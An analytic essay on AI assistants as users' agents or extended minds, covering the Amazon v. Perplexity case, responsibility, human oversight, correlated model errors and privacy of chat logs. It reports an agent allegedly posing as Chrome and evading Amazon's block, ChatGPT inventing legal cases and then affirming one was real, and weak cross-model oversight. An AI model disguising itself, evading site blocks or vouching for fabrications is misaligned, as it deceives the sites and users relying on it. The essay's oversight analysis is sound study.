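In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), told Perplexity that agents must identify themselves when they act "purportedly on a customer's behalf". Kaba accused Perplexity of passing Comet off as the Google Chrome browser and of getting round, within 24 hours, Amazon's attempt to block it. The letter also describes a 2024 Perplexity service that ordered goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity was plainly a third party then, and customers risked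 trouble returning items. Comet logs in to the customer's own account, so a very similar service now looks to Amazon like the customer.

In a blog post that Sneos (2025) reposted, Perplexity wrote, "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you." It argued that the assistant visits a website with the user's credentials, permissions and rights, and that it works for the user, not for Perplexity. Being indistinguishable from the user and working for the user are hard to reconcile, because working for someone usually implies being a separate party. Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025) reported that Amazon sued on the day of the post, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as a human user.

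In court, Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details. It argued that the assistant is mere software with no intent apart from what the user directs. Amazon answered that the assistant acts autonomously and that Perplexity's servers direct it. MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025) summarises a filing in which Amazon argued that the assistant, on Perplexity's system, does the sending and receiving even when it goes through a user's computer. Some of the facts support each side, since the assistant starts when the user gives it a task but then sends screenshots of her browser to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for moving around Amazon's site.

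In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's computers, but the order was on hold while Perplexity appealed. At the appeal hearing in June, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung said that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy" and suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then enters Amazon's computers.

The appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that the assistant is a tool and not a person for the purposes of the law. The court needed only to decide whose act the access was, so its ruling does not settle whether the assistant is part of the user. A person can act through a tool that is not part of their mind, as a burglar does when breaking in with a crowbar.

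The court's reasons were also specific to the federal statute against computer hacking. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without permission, and "whoever" implies a person. Because the statute is mainly a criminal law, courts resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime. The court did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as through a claim for damages. It also left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the assistant closely enough to be the one who gains access.

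Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

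Smith pointed out that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service for users. If the user is the one who enters the site, she is also the one who agreed to those terms, so the argument that protected Perplexity may leave its customers in breach of contract. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September, people who sent Muse to shop there saw a warning that using an unauthorised agent violates conditions they had accepted. Amazon nonetheless describes Muse as a third party. Constantin reports that it compared Muse to a food delivery app, which has to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

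Amazon has commercial reasons for wanting agents to identify themselves. It complains, for instance, that they bypass its personalised recommendations. Perplexity has a fair point that a site that can recognise an agent can also block it. But if an assistant is indistinguishable from its user, a shop can't know whether a person answered when it asks the user to confirm an order. A shop could let agents browse and fill a basket, then ask for the user's fingerprint on her phone before taking payment. That would show that she was there without giving the shop a reason to care which assistant she uses.

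### Who answers for what the assistant does

People can act without being responsible, so deciding whose act something is doesn't fully settle who deserves blame for it. Telakivi and colleagues count someone as a moral agent if she can choose freely, can use moral reasons to work out what she ought to do, and is motivated and able to act on her conclusion. They then imagine devices that supply or remove one of these capacities.

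Riku can't read other people's emotions, so he often fails to notice that he has upset someone. A helmet that recognises emotions from faces and voices lets him take those emotions into account, so other people can now fairly hold him responsible in situations where they couldn't before. Reko, a busy father, starts using an AI assistant on his phone that plans his day, suggests replies to messages and sometimes advises him to drop a task. After a while he feels he is no longer in charge. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that his choices come from the device and that it has undermined his moral agency.

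Reko's assistant decides what to do and Reko does it, so the two have in effect exchanged the roles of principal and agent, though the case is less clear than the paper suggests. A government minister may spend all day following a diary her office drew up, and she is still responsible for where she goes, because she could change the diary if she saw a reason to. Reko may be able to do the same even though he feels out of control. The example works mainly because Telakivi and colleagues stipulate that the device manipulates him.

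They are inclined to count Riku's helmet as part of the agent, and Reko's assistant as something outside the agent that suppresses it. They defend this distinction by arguing that the capacities that make someone a moral agent belong to that agent, so a device that supplies one of these capacities is part of the agent and a device that blocks one is not.

The rule doesn't quite allow Mina to claim her assistant's good purchases as her own and blame the device for the printer, because it concerns capacities, not results. One bad purchase leaves Mina as able to choose as she was before, so the printer purchase is as much hers as the ink purchase. But most of an assistant's mistakes are like this, so the rule is little help with them. Telakivi and colleagues also cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, who argue that the largest questions about responsibility stay the same whether we call the device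 part of the person or only an influence on her.

Someone who has lost control may still be responsible for having given it up. Telakivi and colleagues say that the right judgment depends partly on whether the person chose the device and knew the risks. We blame a drunk driver who couldn't brake in time for drinking before driving. Similarly, it is more reasonable to blame Mina for giving an assistant access to her accounts and a vague instruction than for a click she never saw. The company that made the assistant may share the blame if it made broad access the default.

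Courts have had an easier task with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the result, which cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London compared a lawyer's duty to check AI research to the duty to check a trainee's work or the results of an internet search. It made no difference to the court whether the lawyer relied on another party, such as a trainee, or on a tool, such as a search engine.

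The lawyer would also be responsible if ChatGPT were part of the lawyer's mind. The invented cases would then be the lawyer's own false beliefs, but a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court certifies that its claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, and an honest false belief doesn't replace that inquiry. A business can't avoid responsibility by calling its assistant a separate party, either. When a customer sued Air Canada over wrong advice from the chatbot on its website, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

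These rules work because they make a named person or company accountable. A lawyer's signature also implies that the lawyer has made the required check. Most users have made no promise to check anything, and even a lawyer's check can be superficial. Before the court demanded an explanation, Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the invented cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that the case was real.

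## Who checks the output if the assistant is part of the checker?

A check is useful only if its result could differ from the work being checked. When Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT about a case it had invented, whatever had led it to invent the case was also likely to lead it to say the case was real, so its answer was almost no evidence that the case existed.

Bookkeepers guard against this with a rule called separation of duties, under which no one person handles a payment from start to finish. The clerk who pays a firm's suppliers, for example, doesn't also compare the firm's records with its bank statements. The rule is best known as a protection against theft, but it also helps with honest mistakes. A clerk who wrongly believes that a supplier's prices include tax will enter the invoices wrongly, and her entries will look right to her when she checks them. A colleague may not share the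 belief, and so may catch the error. American law applies the same idea to accounting firms, which since 2002 may not audit a listed company whose books they also keep.

If an assistant is part of its user's mind, a user who reviews its output is reviewing her own work, and an auditor would want someone else to do it. But a clerk who checks her own work runs into trouble because she brings the same belief to both tasks, and two separate parties can share a belief too. A user who learned from her assistant what a good answer looks like is badly placed to judge its answers, even if the assistant is only a tool or an adviser.

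### How many errors get through

Suppose Mina's assistant summarises supplier contracts for her studio, and 5% of the facts it reports are wrong, or 50 in every 1,000. If Mina knows the business well and catches 60% of the errors, she corrects 30 and misses 20, so 2% of the facts are still wrong.

Now suppose Mina learned most of what she knows about contracts from the assistant. When it reports a notice period of ninety days, she compares this with what it told her last month about normal notice periods, and ninety days seems fine. If she catches only 10% of the 50 errors, she corrects 5 and 45 get through, which leaves an error rate of 4.5%.

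The two detection rates are invented, and most users' rates probably fall between them. If the assistant supplied the standard Mina checks against for half of the errors, she would catch 35% of all errors, and 3.25% of the facts would still be wrong.

A borrowed standard also misleads her about how accurate the assistant is. If she finds 30 errors in 1,000 facts, she knows that at least 3% are wrong. If she finds only 5, the assistant appears to be wrong 0.5% of the time when the true rate is 5%, and she seems to have a good reason to check less in future.

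A second reader can help. Let *e* be the share of facts that are wrong, *d*₁ the share of errors that Mina catches, and *d*₂ the share of the errors *she missed* that the second reader catches. The share of facts that are still wrong at the end is

*e*(1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂).

The table assumes that a colleague with independent judgement catches 60% of what Mina missed and one who relies on the same model catches 10%.

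| Who reviews the 1,000 facts | Wrong facts left |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 |
| Mina, using her own knowledge | 20 |
| Mina, using her own knowledge, then an independent colleague | 8 |
| Mina, using the assistant's standards | 45 |
| Mina, using the assistant's standards, then an independent colleague | 18 |
| Mina, using the assistant's standards, then a colleague who relies on the same model | about 40 |

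These figures overstate how well the second reader would do, because the errors Mina missed are likely to be the harder ones. The colleague who relies on the same model may do even worse than the table suggests. If he would catch the same five errors as Mina, *d*₂ is zero and his review finds no further errors, even though the contract now has two signatures.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

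Mina can look up a notice period. But when she checks whether a paragraph says what she thinks, she can only compare it with her own opinion, and an assistant can change that opinion while she writes.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had set it to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with either version were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

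Few of them noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30% of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced.

What people wrote shifted by about half a standard deviation, while their beliefs shifted by about a fifth of one. Presumably, some writers could still have noticed that their post went further than they would, so their own review of it had some value.

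Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested more divisive questions, such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with over 2,500 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. People who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position on a five-point scale, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Those who accepted none of the suggestions, about 30% of participants according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, also moved closer. PsyPost adds that the suggestions had more effect than the same arguments in a fixed list. So rejecting an assistant's words doesn't keep a writer's judgement independent of them.

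In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Naaman said that the researchers also warned people about the bias, both before and after, and "nothing helped". But in the experiment in which students classified tissue samples, a warning did make them less likely to pick up an AI system's bias. A student who distrusts the system can look at the tissue again, whereas a writer who distrusts a suggestion about the death penalty can only check it against an opinion that the suggestion may already have changed.

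*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) clarifies how this happens. It combines logs of 1,291 writing sessions with interviews in which 19 writers watched replays of their own sessions. Writers often started judging a suggestion before they had worked out what they thought, and then developed the idea it contained. Topics from the suggestions appeared in the finished essays even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The writers still felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

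A writer's feeling that an AI's text reflects their opinion is poor evidence that they have really checked it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers wrote a paragraph, edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it, and chose between the two. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. They may have been right, since people often recognise a better statement of their view when they see one, but a writer whose opinion had shifted towards the AI version would say the same.

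All three of these opinion experiments used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted, and measured attitudes soon after people finished writing. They don't show how long the shift lasts or how large it is with an ordinary assistant.

### Models that make the same mistakes

A user who can't fully trust her own review might ask a different company's model to check the assistant's output. This helps less than it seems to, because different models often make the same mistakes.

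*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A user who picks the two best models available may therefore get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

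Models also tend to give higher marks to models similar to themselves. In one example from Goel, Strüber and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), a large Qwen model graded written answers from two other models. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across nine judge models, Goel and colleagues found that similarity to the judge raised a model's marks even after they controlled for that model's accuracy.

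Those models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got any of 305 multiple-choice questions wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The paper's conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and their average score was only about 75%, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from polling them all.

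Instead of taking a vote, Mina could put each question to a second model and look up the answer whenever the two disagree. Suppose both models are wrong 5% of the time. If their errors were independent, and they gave the same wrong answer in a third of the cases where both were wrong, about one error in 1,200 facts would go undetected. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the facts that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the two agree on 30% of the first model's errors, and 15 wrong facts in 1,000 go undetected.

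That is 18 times as many as with independent errors, but fewer than the 20 that get through when Mina relies on her own knowledge. She would have to look up only about 60 facts in 1,000, and 35 of them would be wrong. So a second model is useful for flagging possible factual errors, provided she doesn't treat agreement between the models as proof.

People may well mistake an AI system's output for an independent check on their own judgment. Margondai and colleagues report that radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues treated an AI system's prediction as independent of their own reading. Both were based on the same image, so a misleading shadow could cause the same error in each.

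### Review that makes the work worse

The arithmetic so far leaves out the right answers that a reviewer changes to wrong ones. Suppose Mina does this to 1% of the 950 facts that the assistant got right, which adds about ten errors. If she catches 60% of the assistant's errors, her review still reduces the total from 50 to about 30. If she catches only 10%, the total rises to about 55, so her review makes the output worse.

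Something like this may explain why, in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, adding a person to a stronger AI made the results worse, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. Adding AI to a stronger person improved them by 0.46. Across all the experiments, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The systems tested are old, so these results mostly describe the past, and Margondai and colleagues stress that they varied enormously between experiments. The averages don't show that a weaker partner is useless. Someone who is worse than the AI overall could still improve its work by stepping in only where she has information it lacks, such as that a supplier changed its terms last week.

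A better assistant can also make its reviewer worse. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, recruiters with a higher-quality AI system read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Mina could similarly lose most of the benefit of an upgrade. If a new model cut the assistant's error rate from 5% to 2%, but she relaxed and caught 10% of the errors instead of 60%, the rate of uncaught errors would fall only from 2% to 1.8%.

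### What the law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware that she may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias.

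These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Most personal use of an assistant will fall outside the article, but a company that sells an assistant for ranking job applicants will have to comply.

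Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This is the closest the article comes to separation of duties. But "separately" applies to the people, not their tools, so two officers who each asked the same assistant for a second opinion might satisfy the wording without giving two independent judgements.

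The article leaves open what makes oversight effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) propose that an effective overseer needs enough power to affect what the system does, adequate knowledge of the situation, control over her own behaviour, and intentions that suit the role.

A recruiter who uses an assistant to rank applicants has the power that oversight requires, since she can ignore the ranking. Her self-control may fail late in the day, as it did for the coding testers who approved dangerous commands after many harmless ones. Her intentions may not suit the role if her employer rewards her for filling posts quickly. If she also learned from the assistant what a strong application looks like, she lacks some of the knowledge she needs, and she is unlikely to notice the gap by trying harder. She can hardly have adequate knowledge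 of the assistant's mistakes without independence from it, even though independence isn't a separate condition on the list.

Green surveyed 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't perform the functions the policies give them. Such policies can then make a flawed system look acceptable. Margondai and colleagues note that Fink has since applied this argument to Article 14.

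In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers are unreliable, so he distrusts them as well as the AI. He borrows from democratic government, which doesn't depend on officials being wise or honest. He suggests that overseers should have to justify their decisions, make them jointly with others, serve for limited periods and answer to outside review.

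An institution can be distrustful without asking each person in it to be, so institutional distrust is compatible with automatic endorsement, even though the two seem like opposites. A shop counts the money in a cashier's till at the end of the day, but she doesn't have to doubt her arithmetic every time she gives change. Similarly, an employee could accept her assistant's answers as readily as Otto accepts what he wrote in his notebook, while someone else checks a sample of her work.

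She can't also be the official overseer of those answers. Under Article 14, an overseer is expected to watch for signs that she is relying on the system too readily, and a person who meets Clark's endorsement condition has usually stopped watching for them. A person therefore becomes less suitable to check an assistant as it comes closer to being part of her mind.

### The case for co-regulation

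In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) draw a very different lesson from the same closeness. They argue that safety has to come from designing the human and the AI as one cognitive system, and can't come from constraining AI as an outside system. They call this approach cognitive co-regulation, in which each party shapes and limits the other's thinking and neither fully controls the result.

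Their main reason is that the usual picture of control assumes the supervisor and the system are separate, and they are becoming less so. An assistant now influences what its user notices, which options she considers and when she decides. They use the System 0 proposal to argue that much of this influence occurs before she begins to deliberate, and that ordinary oversight doesn't cover that stage. They add that examining only the AI doesn't reveal the failures they consider most important, such as users losing skills or handing over the authority to decide what is credible.

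Earlier research on automation tries to address this problem by choosing how much to automate and helping people trust machines to the right degree. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that this research assumes a supervisor can always recover control. An agent that works through many steps may disrupt her supervision before she can step in, and the assistant may already have changed how she thinks about supervising it. The experiments on writing support their argument, because people's opinions shifted even when they accepted no suggestions and so kept full control of the text.

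Critics might also object that real coordination needs partners who share goals and adapt to each other at a similar pace. Gutoreva and colleagues reply that people coordinate well in unequal pairs, such as an expert and a novice. They want each party to do what the other can't: the person sets goals and makes value judgements, and the AI finds patterns and works through possibilities. They also want assistants to give reasons, signal uncertainty, show where information came from and offer more than one source.

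They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested the framework and that its central terms are hard to measure. It also groups very different kinds of AI together, and assumes that people and AI continually influence each other, which may be true only after long use or for some tasks. System 0 is itself still a theoretical proposal.

### Can a pair regulate itself?

A user and an assistant can come to agree while both are wrong, just as two clocks that keep adjusting to each other can agree while both are an hour slow. This could happen if the user corrects the assistant's answers by standards she got from it and the assistant adapts to her corrections, so that they disagree less and less.

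Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how closely the person's decisions and the AI's track each other over time, and how far her conclusions depart from its suggestions. Both measurements show how tightly the two are coupled, but checking whether they are right requires an answer that neither of them supplied.

Several of their own recommendations are good, and they work because they bring in information from outside the pair of user and assistant. An assistant that shows its sources lets the user read what someone else wrote, and one that offers several sources lets her compare them. Even the expert and the novice can usually find out from a customer, or from the work itself, when both are mistaken.

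Constraining the AI from outside can still help. A $50 spending limit would have stopped Mina's assistant from buying the $420 printer, whatever the assistant had done to her thinking. Limits like this work well where someone can say in advance what must not happen, but they do little about an assistant that slowly makes its user worse at judging contracts.

Gutoreva and colleagues are right that checking only the AI would miss some failures. A tester looking for false statements could find that every suggestion about the death penalty was accurate, even though the people who read the suggestions drifted to one side. That failure involved both the users and the assistant, and it took outside researchers, Williams-Ceci and colleagues, to find it by comparing those users with people who had written without the assistant.

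The defensible part of the position is therefore that outside checks should cover what the user and the assistant do together, as well as what the assistant does alone. An auditor would likewise check the work a clerk does with her calculator, as well as the calculator itself. Gutoreva and colleagues could accept such checks, since in places they reject only outside control of either party alone.

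### Four ways to check

The table compares four arrangements for Mina, starting from the case where she catches 10% of the errors and leaves 45 wrong facts in 1,000. The figures use the earlier assumptions about her, her colleague and the second model.

| Arrangement | Wrong facts left in 1,000 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided review: Mina sets the assistant aside and checks the contracts herself | 20, if she still has the knowledge to catch 60% | Her knowledge may have come from the assistant |
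| A colleague who doesn't use the assistant | 18 | Cost, and the colleague may defer to Mina |
| A different model, with disagreements looked up | about 14 | Misses the errors that both models make |
| Spot checks of Mina and the assistant together | 45, until someone acts on the results | Finds a problem only after some errors have got through |

Unaided review works best if it comes first. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI for help, so that he knows the original idea was his. Doing this doesn't make a person immune to the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI system's answer. When it disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. But writing an answer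 down first leaves a record, so a colleague who is short of time could read only the cases where Mina changed her mind.

A colleague is the most versatile of the four, because he can question Mina's goals as well as her facts. He might ask why the studio is signing a three-year contract at all, a question a second model would raise only if someone thought to prompt it. To stay independent, he should read the contract before he sees the summary or hears Mina's opinion, and he shouldn't use the same assistant to check it.

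The second model has the best numbers and costs very little, but those numbers depend on a guess about how often the two models fail together. It also helps only where Mina can look up the right answer. If she asks two assistants whether to lend her sister money, she learns that the question is open if they disagree and rather little if they agree.

Spot checks don't protect any particular decision, but they are the only one of the four that shows whether the others are working. Margondai and colleagues recommend planting known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. If someone planted just 20 in the summaries, Mina would catch about 12 using her own knowledge and about 2 using the assistant's standards, and chance would rarely make the two cases hard to tell apart. Checking 100 facts she had already accepted would be much less informative, because it would turn up about two errors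 in the first case and four or five in the second.

Whoever plants the errors should get Mina's agreement to the tests in advance, and must remove the errors before she signs anything. They should also write the errors without the assistant's help, or base them on mistakes it has made in past contracts. Otherwise the tests may contain only the sort of error the assistant has taught her to look for.

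## May outsiders inspect or change an assistant that is part of someone's mind?

Anyone who tests Mina and her assistant together has to read their conversations, and should ask her first. Providers, courts and police often read people's conversations with assistants without asking. If an assistant is part of its user's mind, they may be reading the user's thoughts, and a provider that updates the assistant may be altering those thoughts.

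In 1998, Clark and Chalmers said that interfering with someone's surroundings might in some cases be as serious as interfering with the person. Chalmers later went further, writing that if his smartphone is part of him, stealing it is more like assault than theft (quoted in Autonomy's *The ethics of extension*).

### Is breaking someone's computer an assault?

Carter and Palermos argue for this suggestion in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*. Assault includes intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental or other faculties. An outside object can partly constitute those faculties if it is well enough integrated with her thinking, so intentionally compromising it is plausibly assault.

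They draw the first premise partly from a 1994 English ruling that bodily injury may include injury to the parts of the body responsible for a person's "mental and other faculties". They think this defines injury by what a part does, whatever it is made of. But the ruling refers to parts of the *body*, so a judge could accept the extended mind thesis and still find that a laptop isn't part of the body. In *Why Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act Needs "Mental Data"*, White and Skorburg (2023) want the law to protect extended minds, and they propose adding "parts of the environment" to the wording, which suggests that it doesn't already cover laptops.

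For the second premise, Carter and Palermos use a stricter test than Clark and Chalmers. The person and the object must continuously affect each other while the person carries out a task. A shopping list and a phone number stored on a SIM card both fail because neither responds to the person using it. By this test, an address that an assistant only stores isn't part of its user's mind, but a long exchange in which the user and the assistant revise a plan together may be.

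Carter and Palermos's best case is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colours and wears a device, fixed to his skull, that turns colours into sounds. In 2012, police officers tried to pull it off his head. Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged only the device and scrambled the colours he hears. It would seem wrong to call that property damage. If people generally agree, that might even support the idea of extended cognition. Ruiz Rivera's *Personal assault, property damage, and the hypothesis of extended cognition* investigates this possibility. But our reaction may depend on the device being attached to his skull, and no AI assistant is attached to its user in this way.

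One objection is that people can replace a broken laptop and restore its contents from a backup. Carter and Palermos reply that a perfect bionic arm would be replaceable too, and destroying one would still be an attack on its owner. They concede that backups weaken their argument about today's hardware, but say that attacks on online accounts and on backups remain serious. This matters for assistants because much of what a user would miss if she lost her assistant is in her account with the provider.

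The argument covers only intentional harm. A hacker who wipes someone's assistant to hurt her may meet that condition, but a company that retires a model to save money doesn't. Carter and Palermos conclude only that the idea deserves serious consideration.

### Mental data

Palermos has also argued for stronger privacy for "mental" data. He counts data as mental if they change as the person uses them, fit together with her other information, and sit in an application integrated with her thinking. He wants technical measures that would make such data practically impossible for others to obtain, as well as laws against taking them.

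His reason is that devices are much easier to read than brains. According to Capriati (2026), in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*, Palermos discusses a 2023 experiment in which researchers used brain scans and AI to work out roughly what people were thinking. The experiment required a lengthy procedure and a cooperative subject, whereas someone who gets into a phone can read its owner's stored memories in full.

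Capriati objects that thoughts and stored data differ in kind. People can copy data between devices because they are already in words, pictures or sounds, while thoughts may never fit exactly into language. Capriati thinks this is why mind-reading seems so much worse than searching a phone. The difference is real, but it doesn't clearly support weaker protection for data. When ChatGPT records that a user fears failure in career decisions, the entry leaves out most of what the fear is like, but an employer who read it could still learn a good deal.

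A commentary, *Equivocation and Impracticality in Spyridon Palermos' "Data, Metadata, Mental Data?"* (2023), objects that Palermos would protect evidence of serious crimes even from a warrant, including images of child abuse, which are illegal even to possess. This objection seems decisive against absolute protection, because a criminal shouldn't be able to shield evidence by integrating it into his thinking.

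White and Skorburg defend the concept of mental data with the example of a dieting app. Records of when, where and with whom someone eats can reveal that she is bingeing or fasting, and the app may become part of how she controls her eating. They wanted a Canadian AI bill, which lapsed in 2025, to treat such apps as high-impact. They answer critics who find the concept too disputed for legislation by pointing out that Britain protects octopuses and crabs as sentient animals, although philosophers still argue about sentience. That reply is fair, but the records would be sensitive even if the app were only a diary and played no part in controlling her eating.

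### What the providers read

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations automatically, and trained staff review those its software flags, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). These reviewers can ban a user or refer the case for deeper investigation. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. Its criteria are flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target or a date.

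OpenAI applies different rules to requests from the police. Under its policy on government requests (2026), American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to obtain what a user wrote, but a subpoena is enough for other account information. OpenAI tells the user before it hands anything over, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. It may disclose data without a warrant to prevent death or serious injury.

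Anthropic also monitors conversations for violations of its rules, and banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Many of these accounts were presumably spam or duplicates, but a ban can cut a heavy user off from everything she keeps with the assistant. Users can opt out of having their conversations used for training, but the opt-out did not cover conversations flagged for safety review in a version of the privacy policy quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Tech Jack Solutions reports that a version of the policy in force since July 2026 lets Anthropic share consumers' data with the police on a good-faith belief, without a court order.

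None of this is compatible with the privacy Palermos wants. If only the user could read her conversations, the provider's staff couldn't review the ones that suggest she is about to hurt someone.

### Reasons to look

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police, and the killer then opened another. The province, survivors and victims' families are suing the company. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California had ordered most of the conversations made public on 8 December, withholding those about weapons and explosives.

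OpenAI had argued for keeping the conversations sealed, partly by citing Canadian privacy law. The judge noted that no person or public body in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, and that the province opposed the sealing. She also said a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT replied to someone who said she was a struggling minor. Conversation logs are evidence about the assistant as well as the user, so protecting them as strictly as thoughts would also protect the company from scrutiny.

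Someone who consults an assistant constantly and never questions it has the strongest claim that it is part of her mind, and so the strongest objection to anyone reading its logs. But she also has the most to gain from inspection, because she is unlikely to notice if the assistant starts misleading her.

Outsiders can check a lot without reading anyone's thoughts against their will. The researchers who tested answers about voting asked the questions themselves. Zaman and Hoque relied on volunteers, and Sharma and colleagues used software to look for patterns across a very large sample. These methods can show how often an assistant fails and for which users. They don't help a court that needs to know what one person asked and what the assistant replied.

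Regulators will sometimes want records too. The European Union's AI Act will let authorities request the automatic logs of high-risk systems once its postponed duties apply, but personal assistants rarely count as high-risk.

### Are conversations with an assistant privileged?

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, was charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After he learned that prosecutors were investigating him, he used Claude to work out possible defences. FBI agents who searched his home seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. His lawyers claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. They also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for a case, typically by a lawyer or at a lawyer's direction.

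Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, rejected both claims because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff also held that Heppner couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect conversations, train on them and disclose them to authorities. The documents weren't like private notes a client makes for a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with "a third-party, Claude".

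Rakoff thus treated the assistant as another party. But Heppner would probably have lost even if Claude had been part of his mind. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) point out that the result would likely have been the same if he had written his ideas on a legal pad and the FBI had taken the pad from his desk.

A paper notebook raises a harder question for the extended mind thesis than a chatbot does. In the United States, police with a warrant can generally seize and read someone's papers, but they can't force her to testify against herself. They could therefore take an incriminating address from Otto's notebook, while Inga could refuse to tell them the same address from memory. If both addresses are beliefs in the same sense, the law protects Otto less because his illness makes him rely on a notebook. A defender of the thesis could call for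 better protection for Otto, but that protection would have to cover paper as well as AI.

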